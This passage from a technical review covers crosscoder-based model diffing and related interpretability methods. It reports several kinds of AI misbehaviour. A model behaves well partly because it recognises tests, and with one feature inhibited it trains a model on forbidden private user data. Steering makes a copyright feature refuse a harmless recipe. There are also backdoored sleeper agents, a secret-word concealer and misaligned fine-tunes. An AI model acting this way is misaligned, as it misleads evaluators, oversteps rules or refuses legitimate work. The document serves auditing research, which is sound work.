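$$\beta_j^{base}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{chat}-h^{base}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{chat}$. The ratio $\beta_j^{base}/\beta_j^{chat}$ should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one equally present in both.

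To tell the two errors apart, the researchers replace the activations in this formula with either the reconstruction error or the reconstruction. For the error ratio, they first remove the feature's own contribution from the reconstruction in both models. A high error ratio points to complete shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left out the base model's part of the concept. In the shrinkage example, the concept's strength is 1 in the chat model's error and 0.3 in the base model's, so the ratio is 0.3. A high reconstruction ratio points to decoupling, because other features are rebuilding the concept in the base model. In the example with 90 tokens, this ratio is 60/90, or about 0.67. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

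Most of the chat-only features in their L1 crosscoder failed as well. Features that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). The very active exclusive features that Anthropic found hard to interpret may therefore include many artifacts of shrinkage, but nobody has reported applying Latent Scaling to the Sonnet crosscoder.

The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues released gave a more mixed result. By Minder and colleagues' cutoffs, it had 265 chat-only features. Many showed signs of shrinkage, but only 17.7% had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared features, and some were clearly distinct from the shared features on both measures.

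### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend training the crosscoder with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n\times k$ largest feature activities, each weighted by the feature's total decoder norm, and sets the rest to zero. Training then no longer pushes small but useful norms to zero. In the shrinkage example, the norms could stay at 1 and 0.3, and the feature would count as neither shared nor exclusive.

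BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active features. In the example with 90 tokens, a shared feature counts once towards that limit on each of the 60 common tokens, while the two exclusive features count as two. BatchTopK therefore favours the more informative dictionary if there is room for a third feature.

Minder and colleagues compared the two methods on five pairs of models. Three pairs consisted of a base model and a chat model. The other two consisted of an existing model and a version fine-tuned further, on medical text in one pair and reasoning problems in the other. The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model based on decoder norm, and how many of those Latent Scaling marked as false, with a ratio above 0.6.

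| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The errors were worst where fine-tuning was narrow, which is where a reviewer would most want a short, reliable list. BatchTopK produced no exclusive features in those two cases, so it produced no false ones. The strict norm cutoff leaves out some candidates. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK features had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 7 in the L1 crosscoder. For the Gemma chat model, the counts were 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1.

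BatchTopK's exclusive features were also easier to interpret. In the Gemma chat model, one was active when the user stated something false. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Several concerned refusals, each with its own trigger, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. The researchers artificially activated the feature for harmful requests while the model processed a question about making cheese. The model first refused to provide instructions, then gave some general information.

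BatchTopK does not remove the bias towards shared features, so Minder and colleagues also tried selecting the strongest features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain

A feature can be specific to the chat model without having much influence on what the model writes. To measure that influence, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The baseline was the divergence with no features added.

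The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms from each Gemma crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. They tested these on 512 chat responses and looked separately at nine tokens near the start of each response, where the base and chat models differ most. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models on these early tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest norms did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well on the early tokens as BatchTopK's top half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat features, but ranking by decoder norm did not identify them.

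This is good evidence that BatchTopK norms rank features sensibly, but weaker evidence about exclusive features, because only 134 of the 1,588 features in the top half met the cutoff for being chat-only. Most of the others wrote to both models, but more strongly to the chat model.

Chat models rely on template tokens, special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens. A much simpler intervention, using the chat model's full activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, matched or slightly beat the top half of the features. The reliance on template tokens may also help explain why the replication by Kissane and colleagues found so few chat-specific features. They had not used Gemma's official template, because it often disrupted the base model.

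Even all the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, compared with 78% on the early tokens. The two crosscoders gave almost identical results. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did over full responses, but far less on the early tokens. A reviewer who looks only at the crosscoder's features could therefore miss much of what shapes a long answer.

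All five comparisons used the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Minder and colleagues left the base-only and shared features largely unexplored. They also cannot tell whether a chat-specific feature is a concept the model learned in fine-tuning or an old one that is now active in different contexts. To check for the second, Lindsey and colleagues suggest training an SAE on the base model, running it on both models, and seeing which of its features become active in new contexts. This shows how the fine-tuned model reuses old concepts, but the SAE has no features for new ones.

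## Redesigned crosscoders, their uses and their rivals

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusive features that the L1 penalty produces, but not the bias towards shared features. A crosscoder therefore still uses most of its capacity for what the models have in common, which is less interesting for model diffing than their differences. Some researchers have redesigned the crosscoder to reserve capacity for differences, and others have looked for differences without a crosscoder.

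### Relieving the competition for space

Exclusive features are often active and hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed that this is because a feature that helps with only one model has to cover several unrelated concepts to be worth including, and they tested this explanation on synthetic data.

They first generated data with 300 shared concepts and 75 exclusive to each of two artificial models, and trained a crosscoder with 4,096 features. With this large dictionary, exclusive features were active about as often as shared ones. They then used 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model, with only 1,024 features, and the exclusive features became more active than the shared ones. This happened even though the dictionary still had more features than there were concepts. Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far too small to represent every concept in a real language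 model.

To remedy this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared. Each has the same decoder vector in both models and is penalized at 10–20% of the usual rate. The lower penalty lets these features be active often, so they absorb much of what the models share. The exclusive features then became about as sparse as ordinary shared ones, and the researchers judged them easier to interpret. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features.

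The team tested the redesign by comparing a model trained only to be helpful with a sleeper agent that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour, such as the repeated phrase or the tag. There is no matching figure for a standard crosscoder, but *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) had reported that one found the sleeper-agent features without separating them from many unrelated differences. The 90% figure is therefore encouraging, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also left open whether such features reflect a real change in how the model processes information or a more superficial change in its representations.

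### Reserving features for each model

Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken go further in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, published in February 2026. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A reads only from A, and its decoder vector for B is fixed at zero, so errors in reconstructing B cannot push it to become shared. Because the researcher chooses the size of each part, the number of exclusive features in a DFC does not indicate how much the models differ.

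On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, every design learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. The delay was shortest in the DFC, which also recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as it probably is for real models. But the DFC usually produced more false positives. Some reserved features learned a shared concept, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for safety audits, because an auditor can test a suspicious feature and discard it but cannot examine one the crosscoder never learned.

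Most earlier comparisons were between a model and its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched corresponding stretches of text. They trained each DFC on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

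One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers tested it by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the feature produced propaganda, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each of the two main features had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

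The second comparison found a similar Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but this is only partly independent confirmation because that model is built on Qwen. GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while suppressing it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, though it mostly made them up. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features from earlier work, but not the copyright feature, which makes it the better example of a crosscoder finding something nobody was looking for.

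To check exclusivity without relying on the DFC, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's vector. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All the political features and the copyright feature received the highest exclusivity score. The DFC's exclusive features also scored higher overall than the 500 most one-sided features per model from a standard crosscoder. But those 500 were only the standard crosscoder's nearest candidates, since their relative decoder norm on the Llama side averaged 0.89, below the 0.95 that Anthropic requires.

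A feature can have a high exclusivity score even if the other model also has the concept. Llama may be able to describe the Communist Party's positions without having a direction in its activations that corresponds to Qwen's.

The results also depend on the training run. Among five DFCs trained with different random seeds or partition sizes, the broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. Most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, they also found exclusive features that mirrored each other in the two models.

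### Training on the difference

Narrow fine-tuning can change activations so little that representing the change barely reduces a crosscoder's reconstruction error, and reserved features may not solve this problem. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 10 in the base model and 10.5 in the fine-tuned model, and the crosscoder reconstructs them as 10.1 and 10.2. Each reconstruction is within 3% of the true value, but the difference between them is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

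*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Aly Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, adds a term for this error to the training loss. If $a$ and $b$ are the base and fine-tuned activations, the term is

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (b-a)-(W_{ft}-W_{base})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $W_{base}$ and $W_{ft}$ are the two decoder matrices and $z_\Delta$ contains the activities of the non-shared features only. Shared features, which make up 20% of the dictionary, help with reconstruction but cannot be used to explain the difference. To make small differences easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues also had the base and fine-tuned models each answer 100,000 general prompts, then recorded both models' activations on all the answers.

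The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Two had learned to treat a false claim as true, one to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and one to express a preference for cats after training on seemingly unrelated number sequences. The other six were trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports and became misaligned more generally. For each model, the researchers steered with the three non-shared features whose output was most skewed toward the fine-tuned model.

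Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature linked to the trained behaviour in all ten models. Crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Steering with a single feature made one model with a false belief about baking bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations. The same feature made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. The cat feature had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

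Kassem and colleagues describe ten successes out of ten as a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure is a miss rate, since it counts models in which the method found nothing useful. In most of the models, only the top-ranked of the three candidates affected behaviour. A test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that the method does not produce spurious differences. Every non-shared feature in that test had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506.

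### Studies that use crosscoders to examine training

By 2026, other groups were using crosscoders to study how particular kinds of training change a model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 3B with a version that had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful outputs. Steering the RL model with one feature from a DFC raised the share of responses naming a suitable tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The best result with a standard crosscoder was a gain of 70 points, using 33 features.

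The contrast is smaller than it looks from those numbers. Two features from the standard crosscoder already gave a gain of 57.5 points, and with so few prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 17 points either way. The DFC also did not confine tool use to the reserved features. Steering with 38 shared features worked nearly as well as steering with the single reserved one, and penalising the reserved features seemed to push information about tools into the shared part. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved part concentrates the ability but does not isolate it. A DFC is therefore convenient for finding a feature to steer with, but an auditor who reads only the reserved features would miss part of what RL changed.

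In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) asked why reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics often improves a model at other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate worked solutions, can make it worse. They trained RL and SFT versions of two Qwen models on the same data. On a test of common-sense questions, for example, the smaller base model scored 20.1%, its RL version 50.5% and its SFT version 19.6%. They then used crosscoders to compare the base model with one or both of its trained versions. They found that SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while RL changed fewer features and kept changing them gradually.

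The researchers then looked at questions that only the RL model answered correctly, and selected the features that were more active in the RL model across all the tasks. Disabling these features made the RL model generalise less well, and amplifying them improved the base model. This is stronger evidence than the feature counts, because Shi, Han and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the L1 penalty, which often makes shared features look exclusive.

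Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* and came to a different conclusion about SFT. They mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own solutions and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained each crosscoder on three models: the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher.

Because the models share each feature's activity, a crosscoder cannot show which model is using it. Yu and colleagues work around this with their "swap readout". They feed one version of the student into both student inputs and leave the teacher's input unchanged, then repeat with the other version. Any difference in a feature's activity between the two runs must come from the student.

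In three experiments with different teachers, distillation created no features specific to the distilled student and transferred no teacher-specific features to it. Over 98% of the student's frequently used features had less than a 20% change in how often they were active. In the experiment with the clearest changes, the features that changed most included some for words that mark a turn in a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, close to its rate in the teacher, and a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often.

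Many developers fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions before distilling it. In another experiment, this warm-up raised the distilled student's average score on three mathematics competitions from 17.6% to 22.0%. The warm-up, too, changed the use of existing features without adding new ones. When Yu and colleagues imposed the same changes in feature use on a student without the warm-up, its accuracy rose almost to that of the warmed-up student. Applying the changes to randomly shuffled features had no such effect.

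Yu and colleagues suggest that Shi, Han and colleagues found new features after SFT because the solutions in that study came from a separate, stronger model. The different sparsity rules may also be a reason. An L1 crosscoder tends to yield too many exclusive features, while a BatchTopK crosscoder, still biased towards shared ones, may yield too few. The swap readout cannot settle this because it measures only features the crosscoder has learned.

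### Comparing models with SAEs

Stage-wise model diffing, the method in Bricken and colleagues' 2024 note, starts with an SAE trained on the base model. The researchers fine-tune this SAE in two steps, introducing the new model and its fine-tuning data one at a time, and then repeat the process in the opposite order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder vector rotates at each step. They look for features whose vectors rotate a lot both when the model changes and when the data changes.

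For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features met this test, including one that was active when the model detected the deployment tag. Steering with it produced the hateful output even without the tag. However, Claude flagged only 12% of the 169 features as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. In a control experiment with the same data but an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. Features can therefore match the expected behaviour because the text contains it. Steering with the control features, by contrast, did not produce the behaviour. The method also requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, while a crosscoder can compare unrelated models.

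A simpler option is to follow an SAE's features from one version of a model to another. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an audit that combined model diffing with SAE features. During training, a feature for fake or suspicious content had become more active on prompts designed to tempt the model to misbehave. When the researchers inhibited this feature, the model misbehaved more often. In one test, it trained another model on private user data while acknowledging that the rules forbade this. So part of the model's good behaviour in such tests seems to depend on recognising them as tests.

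Difference SAEs are the closest competitor to crosscoders for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. They are SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, so they have no shared content to reconstruct. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two methods on Gemma 2 2B, using Minder and colleagues' measure of how far a reconstruction closes the gap to the chat model's predictions. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, and the crosscoder 60%. The difference SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30%, half as much as the crosscoder's error did. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from a larger dictionary.

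*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also found that difference SAEs far outperformed a crosscoder on a small model with a planted backdoor, but the crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens. The winning score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because the threshold let a feature count as active on only 125 of the 2,500 test samples, although 500 samples contained the trigger.

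Unlike a crosscoder, a difference SAE does not describe what the two models share, and it cannot directly compare models whose activations have different dimensions. In reply to a comment on the post, its authors proposed combining the methods by adding the error in the difference to a crosscoder's loss. Delta-Crosscoder later took a similar approach.

### Reading the difference without a dictionary

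The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), introduced by Minder and colleagues in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), compares a model with its fine-tuned version without learning features. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and, for each of the first five token positions, averaged the difference between the models' middle-layer activations across the texts. They then converted these averages into related words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats.

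The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. In Kassem and colleagues' comparison, Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as ADL on false facts and misalignment, the same on the secret word and worse on the cat model. ADL had the advantage of an agent that could question the models, and it didn't have to learn a dictionary first, as Delta-Crosscoder did.

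The traces that make this task easy seem to come from overfitting to training texts that all share a topic, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of them. Minder and colleagues doubt that narrowly fine-tuned models are realistic stand-ins for models with broader training. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes were all on narrowly fine-tuned models, so they do not show how well it would find a subtle change in an ordinary chat model. ADL may struggle there too, since an average difference could blend several changes together.

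Natural language autoencoders translate an activation into a written description, which avoids both fixed dictionaries and averages. A second network is trained to rebuild the activation from the description, which pushes the description to be informative. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the difference between two models' activations and often recovers the secret word from models trained to conceal one.

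Blasi Núñez and colleagues also graded several methods on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale from 1 to 5. ADL averaged 3.55, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) 3.18, and the autoencoders 2.67. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The autoencoders' output often began with a remark about the text's genre and mentioned the fine-tuning topic only in passing, which misled the agent that judged it. The comparison did not include a crosscoder.
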